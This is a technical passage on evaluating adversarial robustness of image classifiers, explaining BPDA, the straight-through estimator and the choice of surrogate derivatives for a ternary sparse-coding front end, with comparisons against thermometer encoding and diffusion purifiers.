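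These classes describe causes, but an evaluator usually sees only symptoms. Pintor and colleagues therefore check for zero gradients and also for gradients that exist but are uninformative. For the second check, they draw 100 random inputs within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and raise a flag if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. This check would normally not flag a ternary front end. A random perturbation that small typically moves a coefficient by about 0.00002, so the code hardly ever changes and the loss looks stable. Whether the check flags k-winners-take-all depends on the width of the plateaus around the image. A stable loss therefore doesn't prove that the gradient is usable, and on a ternary front end only the zero-gradient check would reveal that the attacker has to replace the derivative.

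## Replacing the derivative on the backward pass

A white-box attacker knows what a layer with no usable gradient computes, and can often write down a smooth function that computes nearly the same thing. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used this idea to build a general attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real layer on the forward pass but uses the smooth function's derivative on the backward pass.

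The three-stage model has coefficients z = a(x), code s = q(z) and loss h(s). If q is the blocked layer, the attacker first chooses a differentiable function q̃ whose output resembles that of q. Each PGD step then works as follows.

1. Run the whole real model on the perturbed image x + e and keep the coefficients z.
2. Propagate derivatives back from the loss to the code as usual.
3. At the blocked layer, multiply by the derivative of q̃ at z, where ordinary backpropagation would multiply by the derivative of q.
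4. Carry on back to the pixels as usual, then step and clip.

The direction that comes out is

$$\hat g \;=\; J_a(x+e)^{\top}\, J_{\tilde q}(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_s h(s),\qquad s=q(z).$$

The resulting gradient differs from the true one only in the middle factor. If a model has several blocked layers, each gets its own replacement. Because each step follows an approximate gradient, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses the true gradient. Athalye and colleagues add that BPDA works on layers that have a derivative but not a useful one.

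The atom with an l1 norm of 5 shows how this gets an attack moving. Its threshold is 0.471. Suppose that its coefficient in some patch is 0.50, so the code is +5, and that the loss would rise if the code fell. The true derivative is zero. If the attacker puts 1 in its place, the gradient at the pixels is a negative multiple of the atom, so PGD lowers the pixel values where the atom is positive and raises them where it is negative. A step of 1/255 lowers the coefficient by 5/255, to 0.480, and neither the code nor the loss changes. The second step takes the coefficient to 0.461, and the code drops to 0. The replacement derivative kept pointing the same way while the loss was flat, which was all the attack needed. (This leaves out the other coefficients, which compete for the same pixels.)

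### Writing the replacement into a program

Software for neural networks works out derivatives automatically, but it also lets a programmer supply a separate backward rule for any function. In outline, the attacker writes this:

```
layer BlockedStep:

    forward(z):
        remember z
        return q(z)                    # the real layer

    backward(upstream):                # derivative of the loss at q(z)
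        return upstream * dq_tilde(z)  # derivative of the replacement
```

This version is for a layer that acts on each coefficient separately, as the ternary activation does. The attacker copies the defended model and replaces the original layer with this version. The copy should give the same output as the original model for every image, so if the two disagree on clean images, the attack code has a bug.

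Another way needs no custom rule, only the stop-gradient operator that these programs provide. It passes a value on unchanged and has derivative zero:

$$s=\tilde q(z)+\mathrm{stopgrad}\big(q(z)-\tilde q(z)\big).$$

The two copies of q̃ cancel on the forward pass, leaving q(z). The bracket contributes no gradient on the backward pass, so only the derivative of q̃ is used.

*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same technique outside security, in a simulator that selects one reaction at a time. The forward pass uses the selected reaction, and the derivative comes from a soft mixture of all the options. Raising a temperature setting makes the mixture softer, which gives smoother gradients but a poorer match to the real dynamics. Attackers face a similar trade-off when they choose how steep to make a replacement for the ternary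 activation.

### Why the forward pass stays exact

Athalye and colleagues found that using q̃ in both passes was either "completely ineffective" or many times less effective than BPDA, even though it makes the model differentiable from end to end and gives the attacker the true gradient of a smooth network. It was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it. When they used the replacement on the backward pass only, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed in the original evaluation.

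If an attack on a sparse coding front end uses the identity as the replacement in both passes, the decoder receives the raw coefficients instead of their codes. For example, it receives 0.90 instead of +5, and 0.41 instead of 0. The decoder was trained only on ternary codes, so its gradient at these inputs may have little to do with its gradient at the real code. A smooth staircase would be closer to the real codes than the identity, but it would still be wrong near the thresholds, where the attack tries to change the codes.

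Using q̃ in both passes also changes the attacker's objective. The perturbation is optimised to fool the smooth model and, as in a transfer attack, may not fool the real one. With an exact forward pass, the attacker sees the real loss at every step and can keep the best perturbation found so far.

### The straight-through estimator

The simplest replacement is the identity, whose derivative is 1. Athalye and colleagues present it as the special case of BPDA that suits preprocessors, which are functions g that clean up an image before an ordinary classifier f sees it. Since such a g is supposed to return nearly the same image, they take its derivative to be that of the identity:

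$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker runs the image through g, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. This was enough to defeat JPEG compression and the rounding of pixel values to fewer levels. The attack also used EOT against two other transformations, which were random as well as non-differentiable. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its original evaluation, and the attack reduced this to 0%.

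The technique predates its use in attacks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks with units that output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise, so they propagated derivatives through these units as if they were the identity. They called the estimator clearly biased, but noted that it has the right sign for a single layer of such units, though this isn't guaranteed for more layers. They also tried multiplying the propagated derivative by the slope of a sigmoid, but got better results without it.

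The name has since acquired a second meaning. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for the plain derivative of 1, and others for an estimator derived for units that switch on at random with some probability. The paper also connects the two by showing that adding random noise to the input of a hard threshold makes its average output a smooth curve with an ordinary derivative. A smooth surrogate derivative can therefore be read as an approximation to the true gradient of a noisy version of the network, even if it wasn't chosen with that in mind.

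Success in training is only limited evidence that the estimator will work in an attack. Training adjusts the weights, averages over many examples, and lets the layers before the threshold adapt to the estimator's errors. An attack adjusts one image within a small range, on a network whose weights are fixed and were not trained with the estimator. However, an attacker may take hundreds of steps from many starting points and needs only one wrong label per image. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the estimator works well in practice, but that an unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain training tasks.

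### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, is closer to the ternary activation than JPEG compression is, because it returns a discrete code rather than an image. It replaces every pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the pixel gets brighter, the ones fill the list from the left like the column in a thermometer. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to attack.

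Between thresholds the code doesn't change, so its derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced it with

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the real code. The paper describes rounding down, presumably by mistake, since that would give all zeros. The replacement has slope 1 for the first six entries, which are 1 in the real code, and slope 0 for the last four. The gradient at this pixel value is therefore the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to those six entries.

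The replacement is a crude guide in the ten-level example. Under a perturbation limit of 0.031, the attacker cannot change the code of 0.66, because 0.6 and 0.7 are out of reach, yet the replacement has a nonzero derivative there. A pixel value of 0.68 can rise to 0.711, which switches on the seventh entry. But the replacement has slope 0 for that entry at 0.68, so the attack direction leaves out the one change the attacker could make and depends only on six entries that cannot change. That direction is right only if the seventh entry affects the loss in the same direction as the other six combined.

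The approximate gradient was accurate enough for the attack to work. On CIFAR-10, the inventors' own attack, which searched over the discrete codes, left 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA left 1% at about half that limit and 0% at the full limit. The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using their own attack to generate the training examples, and reported 80% accuracy. Their paper already contained a warning sign, since a transfer attack cut this to 67%. BPDA cut it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding reduced robustness. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

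### When the direction points uphill

Why does a replacement as rough as this work? Part of the answer is that PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. Let g be the direction an ideal attacker would follow, with one entry per pixel value, and let ĝ be the approximation. For a flat layer, g has to mean the slope of the loss over the distances the attacker can cover, since the literal gradient is zero. If the loss is roughly linear over a step of size δ, it changes by

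$$\delta\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\;=\;\delta\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}}|g_i|\;-\sum_{\text{signs differ}}|g_i|\Big).$$

The step raises the loss whenever the entries with the right sign outweigh the others. If all entries matter equally and 60% of the signs are right, the attacker gets 20% of the greatest possible effect. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the greatest possible shift is 96 times the average weight, so this attacker achieves a shift of about 19 times the average weight. Random noise produces a shift of about twice the average weight, roughly a tenth as much.

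Taking many steps also helps when the errors vary from step to step, although such errors still slow the attack. If the sign at one pixel value is right in 60% of steps, independently each time, then 40 steps of 1/255 move that value by 8/255 in the right direction on average, before clipping. If the sign is wrong at every step, the value moves to the wrong edge of its range and stays there, and consistent errors of this kind can defeat the attack.

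For the ternary activation on its own, one can say more. Its output never falls when the coefficient rises. Let gⱼ be the sensitivity of the loss to the code of coefficient cⱼ, and suppose that the attacker could move each coefficient separately, by an amount tⱼ = η wⱼ gⱼ, where η is a step size and wⱼ is any positive surrogate derivative. Then

$$g_j\,\big[q(c_j+t_j)-q(c_j)\big]\;\ge 0\quad\text{for every } j.$$

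With the straight-through estimator or any other positive surrogate derivative, each code either stays the same or moves in the direction the attacker wants. Bengio and colleagues described this guarantee for a single layer.

The guarantee doesn't hold for the full model. An attacker changes pixels, and each pixel can affect several coefficients. When different coefficients require opposite changes to the same pixel, the relative sizes of the surrogate derivatives determine which change the attack makes. A code also changes in jumps, by 5 in the example, so the sensitivity gⱼ at the old code may poorly predict the loss at the new one.

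Theory for deeper networks comes mostly from work on training. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin et al., 2019) studies a network with two linear layers, a quantised activation between them, and inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It proves that with a well-chosen surrogate, the expected surrogate gradient correlates positively with the true gradient of the average loss, so following it downhill reduces that loss. A poor choice makes training unstable near certain local minima, and experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed this instability. The proof relies on averaging over inputs to smooth out the steps, so it doesn't cover an attack on a single image. Attackers still have reason to try more than one surrogate, because a poor choice can do harm even in a network this small.

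### Front ends built to defeat the identity

The attacker needs a replacement whose derivative predicts how the real layer's output changes over the distances that the attack covers. The usual advice is to choose one whose output is close to that of the real layer. Closeness in value is often a sign that the derivative is suitable, and some defenders have set out to remove that closeness. However, two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

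Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, used an attack as a preprocessor. Their front end runs 13 steps of a PGD-like attack on the image against a small auxiliary network, then passes the result to the main classifier, which was trained on images processed the same way. The front end may change the image by several times the attacker's limit of 0.031, so its output can be far from its input. The distance depends on the auxiliary network, so they could vary it and observe the effect on a BPDA attack that replaces the front end with the identity on the backward pass.

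| Auxiliary network | Average distance from the input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under identity BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| 2 epochs of training | 0.036 | 82.4% | 40.0% |
| 5 epochs | 0.067 | 83.0% | 46.4% |
| 20 epochs | 0.136 | 82.7% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 82.9% | 80.5% |

In the last row, the attack barely lowers the model's accuracy. Xiao and Zheng trained a new classifier for each row, so some of the rise in accuracy under attack may be real robustness, but the rise is consistent with the replacement derivative becoming less and less informative.

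Xiao and Zheng also tried replacing only the operations inside the front end that block the gradient, chiefly the sign function in each step. This attack worked when the front end had one or two steps, but almost always failed when it had more than about five, which they attribute to errors that accumulate across steps. A sparse coding encoder is much easier to attack this way, because its gradient crosses the ternary activation only once.

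They took these failures as evidence of robustness, but their own figures leave room for doubt. The best BPDA variant reduced accuracy to 80.2%, while a transfer attack that used no knowledge of the defence reduced it to 78.1%, so here too the attacker with less information did slightly better.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, turned the idea into four requirements for a preprocessor: it should leave predictions unchanged, return an output far from its input, behave randomly and be non-differentiable. Their two designs combine an image compression step with random rescaling or random distortion, and they report attack success below 7% after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT. They tested only targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label and are therefore harder than attacks that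 can cause any error. The BPDA they describe also treats the preprocessor as the identity on the backward pass, an approximation their designs were meant to make inaccurate. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who looks for a better approximation. The same caution applies to sparse coding front ends. Their decoders don't try to reproduce the image, so treating the whole front end as the identity is riskier than it is for JPEG compression.

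### Comparisons with exact gradients

Nobody can measure how much a BPDA attack misses on a truly non-differentiable defence, but evaluators have also used BPDA on defences with gradients, where this can be measured.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) examined BaRT, a defence that puts each image through a random series of transformations such as blurring, cropping and added noise. BaRT's inventors had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used the networks' derivatives in a BPDA attack. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at a limit of 16/255, changing only the source of the derivatives.

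| Derivatives used | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The trained imitations did worse than the identity, which needs no training. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels at most 11 places away, so the network cannot represent a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they receive images that other transformations have already changed. Finally, the gradient is a product with a factor for each transformation, so one bad approximation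 can spoil the whole result. One can add that the networks were trained only to match the transformations' outputs, not their derivatives.

In the fourth row, which is the most useful in practice, using exact derivatives wherever they existed cut accuracy on the full defence from 52.3% to 25.2%. For a sparse coding front end, this result supports replacing only the derivative of the ternary activation and keeping the exact derivatives of the convolutions, decoder and classifier.

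Exact derivatives don't guarantee a strong attack either. The standard EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy on a version of the defence that used only differentiable transformations and was tuned to be as robust as possible. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced this to 6.3% by changing the loss function and the optimiser.

More recent comparisons concern diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. The purifier adds noise to the incoming image, then uses the model to try to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Every step has a derivative, but backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of all the steps. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can take up to 25 GB of memory. Evaluators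 turned to BPDA and other approximations largely to reduce this memory use.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided this by storing only the image after each purification step and recomputing everything else during the backward pass. This keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps, but roughly doubles the running time. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of PGD, averaged gradients over 20 random draws, and scored each image on 50 purification runs. They tested two diffusion purifiers and one that uses an energy-based model to move the image towards more probable images over 1,500 small random steps.

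In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 512 images and three diffusion purifiers, using the identity as the BPDA replacement. Their stronger attack took its gradients from what they call a surrogate process. According to *NADD* (2026), this process runs the denoising with fewer, longer steps, so its gradients are close to the real ones but not exact. Both groups used the same type of classifier and a limit of 8/255.

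| Purifier | Source | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | Du and colleagues | 86.1% | 41.8% (exact) |
| Discrete diffusion | Du and colleagues | 76.5% | 35.5% (exact) |
| Energy-based model | Du and colleagues | 49.8% | 6.1% (exact) |
| DiffPure | Sun and colleagues | 81.9% | 48.0% (shortened process) |
| GDMP | Sun and colleagues | 79.9% | 36.7% (shortened process) |
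| GNS | Sun and colleagues | 88.4% | 56.1% (shortened process) |

BPDA overstated robust accuracy by 32 to 44 percentage points in every case. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, likewise class BPDA using the identity as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. The identity is probably a poor approximation because a purifier is meant to return the same picture whether or not the input contains a small perturbation. Its output usually looks much like its input, but it responds to small changes quite differently from the identity. GDMP has the largest gap of the three purifiers that Sun and colleagues tested, even though it steers the denoising to keep its output close to its input.

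The shortened process also replaces the real purifier, but it is a much better replacement than the identity, so these results count against the identity more than against replacing derivatives in general. Wang and colleagues went further and dropped the exact forward pass too. They computed perturbations on a purifier with just three denoising steps and applied them unchanged to eight other purifiers, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and full diffusion models. At a limit of only 4/255, an average of 80.4% of these attacks succeeded. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which made the transfer easier. Even so, an approximate forward pass can evidently be good enough when the substitute purifier responds to the same changes as the real one.

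BPDA is still used to test new purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it for white-box attacks, with 20 or 200 steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. More steps don't help if the replacement is wrong in the same way every time, as the identity may well be for a purifier. Sun and colleagues' BPDA attack used 20 random draws per step and still fell more than 30 points short.

These gaps don't carry over directly to sparse coding, where the attacker replaces one simple step and can differentiate nearly everything else exactly. But a ternary code has no exact gradient to compare against, so an evaluator can only try several replacements and report the lowest accuracy any of them produces.

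## Choosing a surrogate derivative for the activation

The ternary activation in the Santa Barbara front end has zero derivative, so the attacker has to choose a number to replace it at each coefficient. In 2020, Bakiskan and colleagues compared the derivatives of two functions, the identity and a smooth staircase made from two tanh curves. The staircase gave the stronger attack, by 2.4 percentage points. It was also stronger against the 2021 version of the defence, though the group gave no figures.

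### The identity and the smooth staircase

The identity, or straight-through estimator, gives every coefficient of every atom a derivative of 1.

The staircase uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, mostly between inputs of −1 and 1. The appendix of the 2020 paper adds two of these curves, one centred on each threshold:

$$\tilde q(c)=\frac{\|d\|_1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{c-\theta}{\sigma}\right)+\tanh\!\left(\frac{c+\theta}{\sigma}\right)\right],\qquad \theta=\beta\,\epsilon\,\|d\|_1 .$$

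Here c is the coefficient, ‖d‖₁ is the l1 norm of its atom, θ is the activation threshold, and σ sets the width of each rise, with β = 3 and ε = 8/255 as before. Far below −θ, both tanh terms are close to −1 and the sum gives −‖d‖₁. Between the thresholds they nearly cancel, and far above θ they give +‖d‖₁. The curve therefore has the same three levels as the real activation, but slopes between them where the activation jumps.

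On the backward pass, the attacker uses only the derivative:

$$\tilde q'(c)=\frac{\|d\|_1}{2\sigma}\left[\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{c-\theta}{\sigma}\right)+\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{c+\theta}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

sech²(u) equals 1 − tanh²(u). It peaks at 1 when u = 0 and falls to 0.42 at u = ±1 and 0.07 at u = ±2. The surrogate derivative therefore has one peak at each threshold, and a smaller σ makes the peaks taller and narrower.

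For the atom with an l1 norm of 5, the threshold is 0.471. With σ = 0.25, the smooth derivative peaks at the threshold, with a value of about 10. It is 9.3 at a coefficient of 0.40, 1.8 at 0 and 0.56 at 1.0. The identity's derivative is 1 everywhere.

Neither surrogate predicts the size of the jump. If the attacker lowers the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.46, the code drops by 5, but the smooth derivative predicts a drop of about 0.4 and the identity a drop of 0.04. Scaling every coefficient's surrogate derivative by the same positive factor would not change the attack, because PGD takes the sign of the gradient. The choice of surrogate therefore affects the attack only through the ratios between these derivatives.

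### What the ratios do to the attack direction

Each pixel value contributes to many coefficients, and the surrogate derivatives act as weights when their demands conflict. The approximate gradient at pixel value i is

$$\hat g_i=\sum_j d_{ji}\,w_j\,g_j ,$$

where j runs over the selected coefficients of all patches that contain the pixel, d_ji is the entry of atom j at that pixel value, w_j is the surrogate derivative and g_j is the sensitivity of the loss to code j. In the 2021 front end, the sum can have up to 60 terms, from four patches with fifteen selected coefficients each.

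Suppose only two terms matter, and both atoms have an l1 norm of 5 and the same positive entry at this pixel. The first coefficient is 0.40 and its code is 0. The second is 1.0 and its code is +5. The loss would rise if the first code rose, and three times as fast if the second code fell.

With the identity, the two terms are in the ratio 1 to −3, so PGD lowers the pixel value. This moves the first coefficient away from its threshold, but the second code stays at +5 because no permitted perturbation can bring its coefficient below 0.843. With the smooth derivative, the ratio is 9.3 to −1.7, and PGD raises the pixel value. If the first atom's other pixel values also move in the right direction, each step of 1/255 adds about 0.02 to the first coefficient, which crosses its threshold on the fourth step. The second term would outweigh the first only if the loss were more than 16 times as sensitive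 to the second code as to the first.

The factor ‖d‖₁ in front of the smooth derivative also affects the ratios. When a code switches on, it jumps by the l1 norm of its atom, so for equal sensitivities a code whose atom has norm 6 changes the loss three times as much as one whose atom has norm 2. The smooth derivative roughly reflects this difference. With σ = 0.25, it is about 2.5 times as large at the first atom's threshold as at the second's, while the identity gives both atoms the same weight. Some of the staircase's advantage may therefore come from this factor rather than the bumps. An attack with a constant derivative of ‖d‖₁ would separate the two effects, but the 2020 comparison did not include one.

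### How steep the curve should be

The next table gives the smooth derivative for the same atom at four widths. The attacker can switch a code if the clean coefficient is between 0.314 and 0.627.

| Coefficient | Can the attacker switch its code? | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000003 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.35 | Yes | 0.003 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
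| 0.45 | Yes | 50 | 42 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | No | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000007 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At σ = 0.02, the curve is very close to the real activation, which weakens the attack. Coefficients of 0.35 and 0.45 are both within the attacker's reach, but the larger gets about 17,000 times the weight of the smaller. Where they share pixels, the smaller has practically no influence on the direction.

Numerical precision makes this worse. In single precision, which neural networks commonly use, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 once u exceeds about 9, so a program that computes the bump as 1 − tanh²(u) returns exactly zero. At σ = 0.02, every coefficient more than about 0.18 from both thresholds therefore has zero gradient again.

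At σ = 2, the derivative is almost constant, so the coefficient at 0.90 gets nearly as much weight as the one at 0.45, and much of the attack's effort goes to codes it cannot change. As the curve widens further, the derivative for every coefficient approaches ‖d‖₁/σ, which is the identity apart from the norm factor.

Xiao and Zheng found a similar trade-off when they used finite differences on their own front end, which runs an attack on each image before classification. The estimated derivative vanished when they changed a pixel value by less than 10⁻⁵ and fluctuated severely with larger changes. The size of the change plays much the same role there as σ does here.

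A sensible width for a sparse code depends on how far the attacker can move the coefficient, which is ε‖d‖₁, or 0.157 for the example atom. With σ = 0.25, the bump is above half its peak height for coefficients between about 0.25 and 0.69. This covers the whole switchable range with a small margin on each side, so the width suits this atom fairly well.

It suits other atoms less well because σ is fixed, while the attacker's reach depends on the atom's l1 norm. For a norm of 2, the reach is only 0.063, a quarter of σ. When the norm is below about 1.75, the two bumps merge into a single peak at a coefficient of 0, where the attacker cannot switch anything. Such atoms have most of their weight in a few pixel values and are probably rare. Still, making σ proportional to the norm, for example 0.05‖d‖₁, would avoid the problem without extra computation and leave the example atom's curve unchanged.

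Changing the width does not help with a coefficient whose perturbation budget is already used up, because the surrogate depends on the coefficient's current value, not on how much further it can move. For example, an attacker can push a clean coefficient of 0.70 down only to 0.543, which does not cross the threshold, so its code never changes. As the coefficient falls, the smooth derivative rises from 4.8 to 9.2, and the attack gives it more and more weight. An attacker could avoid this by storing the clean coefficients and setting the surrogate derivative to zero for any that start outside the switchable range.

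### The results from 2020 and 2021

The 2020 comparison used the random version of the defence, so the attack averaged gradients over random draws. It took 20 steps from a single starting point, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack divided each draw's gradient by its Euclidean length before averaging, because this made it stronger. The division kept a draw from dominating the average just because its gradient was large, as can happen when several coefficients are close to their thresholds, where the smooth derivative is largest.

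Without an attack, the model classified 80.06% of images correctly. Robust accuracy was 63.72% with the identity and 61.28% with the smooth derivative, and Bakiskan and colleagues called the two results similar. (Their text once gives the second figure as 60.28%, but all three tables that include it give 61.28%.) *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues), the version published in 2021, reports only the result for the smooth derivative.

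If the attacks covered all 10,000 test images, the difference comes to 244 images, which is probably too many to be due to the choice of test images. But the group reported the two accuracies separately, and the surrogates may have broken different images. An evaluator who counts an image as broken when either attack succeeds would get a robust accuracy of at most 61.28%, and as low as 44.94% if no image was broken by both. The true value is probably much nearer the top of this range because the attacks were so similar, but pooling the results requires no further attacks and can only tighten the bound.

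Two variants of the same defence, each with a retrained decoder and classifier, suggest how much both surrogates missed. These tests used σ = 0.25. Removing the ternary activation, so that the attack needed no surrogate, lowered robust accuracy by almost 23 points, to 38.48%. This could mean that the activation strongly protects the model, or that the surrogate gives the attack poor gradients. A transfer attack, which took its gradients from related models with a differently trained decoder, supports the second explanation. It reduced the complete defence to 39.53% and the variant without the activation to 37.95%, so the activation added less than two points of robust accuracy.

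The other variant kept the activation and removed the dropout. The attack with the smooth surrogate barely lowered its accuracy, from 76.93% on clean images to 76.61%, although the transfer attack lowered it to 34.68%. A surrogate that works reasonably well on one version of a defence can therefore fail on a similar version, and an evaluator who had tried only the smooth surrogate would have concluded that the variant without dropout was by far the most robust of the three.

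For the 2021 defence, which has no random step, Bakiskan and colleagues again found that the identity gave a weaker attack than the smooth derivative. They report that a steepness of 4.0 gave the strongest attack, and they used it for all their published results. Bakiskan's 2022 dissertation, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeats the finding about the identity.

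A steepness of 4.0 is equivalent to the 2020 setting of σ = 0.25, since 1/0.25 = 4, if the steepness multiplies the coefficient itself inside the tanh. If the program first divides the coefficient by the atom's l1 norm, a steepness of 4.0 corresponds to σ = 1.25 for the example atom. The curve would then be much flatter, and a coefficient of 0.40 would get only 1.4 times the weight of one at 1.0, compared with 16 times at σ = 0.25. The group released its attack code, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the definition there before copying the number.

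The group does not report in the 2021 text how many steepness values they tried. They chose the value that gave the strongest attack, which is the right criterion, but they chose it on one defence. There is no particular reason to expect 4.0 to be best for a front end with a different dictionary, patch size or threshold, and the failure on the variant without dropout is a good argument for repeating the search.

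The weaker and stronger attacks also differed in more than the surrogate. Both years' experiments included a deterministic encoder that keeps one coefficient per patch. In 2020, the white-box attack with the smooth surrogate left this model with 65.82% accuracy. Bakiskan reports 44.79% for the baseline white-box attack on the later model, whose clean accuracy was almost the same. The later attack took 40 steps instead of 20 and had ten restarts. If the surrogate was equally steep in both years, the 21-point difference must come from changes like these, and it is far larger than the 2.4 points between the identity and the staircase.

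### Networks with many thresholds in a row

Binarised and spiking networks have more of these flat steps. A binarised network rounds the outputs of its hidden layers to −1 or 1. In a spiking network, each unit adds up its input over several time steps and emits a 1 whenever the total passes a threshold. A gradient-based attack on either network needs a surrogate derivative at every layer, and in a spiking network at every time step as well. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together, so the surrogate's width matters far more than it does in a sparse coding front end.

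For a unit that steps from 0 to 1, a tanh surrogate of width 0.25 has a derivative of 2 at the threshold and 0.14 at a distance of 0.5 from it. In a network with one such step, the attack therefore gives a unit at its threshold 14 times the weight of a unit 0.5 away. Over ten steps, the derivatives multiply to about 1,000 along a path through units at their thresholds, and to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ along a path through units 0.5 away. The gradient then depends almost entirely on a handful of paths. A broader surrogate reduces this imbalance, but it approximates each step less accurately, and those errors also multiply.

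Bengio and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found that the choice of surrogate matters in training, but they did not test attacks. The front end that Xiao and Zheng built does provide such a test, since it applies the sign function, a flat step from −1 to 1, up to 13 times in a row. They tried two smooth replacements for it, tanh(u) and the "soft sign" u/(1 + |u|), whose derivatives are

$$\mathrm{sech}^2(u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{(1+|u|)^2}.$$

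The second falls more slowly far from zero. At u = 3, it is 0.06, compared with 0.01 for tanh. To isolate the effect of the surrogates, Xiao and Zheng switched off the front end's random starting point, then ran 50 PGD steps of size 0.002 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. With either replacement, the attack worked only against front ends with few steps. They also computed perturbations on models whose front ends had up to three steps and transferred them to the full defence, but those attacks failed too.

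This comparison of surrogates varied their shape much more than their width. The input u is the gradient of a small auxiliary network's loss, and its entries may well be far below 1. At u = 0.1, the two derivatives are 0.99 and 0.83, so for small inputs both replacements behave much like the identity. The experiment does not show what effect a steeper curve would have had.

A steeper curve might not have helped, though. Ignoring the limit on the total change, each step of the front end subtracts η times the sign of the gradient from the image, with η = 0.033. With a surrogate s′ in place of the sign function's derivative, the derivative of one step is

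$$I-\eta\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s'(u)\big)\,H ,$$

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the auxiliary network's loss. Replacing tanh(u) by tanh(u/σ) multiplies the second term by 1/σ wherever u is small. With σ = 0.01, it is a hundred times larger, and the attack multiplies thirteen such matrices together. A flat surrogate leaves out most of what the front end does to the image, and a steep one can make the product explode.

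Errors in the surrogate derivative don't compound in this way in the sparse coding front end, which has only one ternary activation. This probably explains why the identity, which ignores the thresholds, came within 2.4 points of the staircase in 2020. The attacker can choose the width roughly, and should gain more from testing a few widely spaced values than from fine-tuning one. In all these networks, the attacker needs to relate the width to how far a perturbation can move each unit. This is easier in a sparse code, because the l1 norm of the atom gives that distance directly. In a deep binarised or spiking network, the distance changes from layer to layer.

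Sometimes no surrogate works because no coefficient is close enough to a threshold for the attacker to switch it. Bakiskan also describes an earlier quantised front end whose filters are trained to polarise their outputs, that is, to gather them in clusters well away from the thresholds. He proves that if the separation is perfect, no perturbation within the limit can change the code. A zero gradient would then be accurate. The group tested this on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and found such filters harder to learn for more complex images. An evaluator whose surrogates all fail on a sparse coding front end can check for polarisation by counting the coefficients inside the switchable range, which takes one forward pass per image and no surrogate. If there are many and the attack still changes few codes, the surrogate is a likely cause of the failure.

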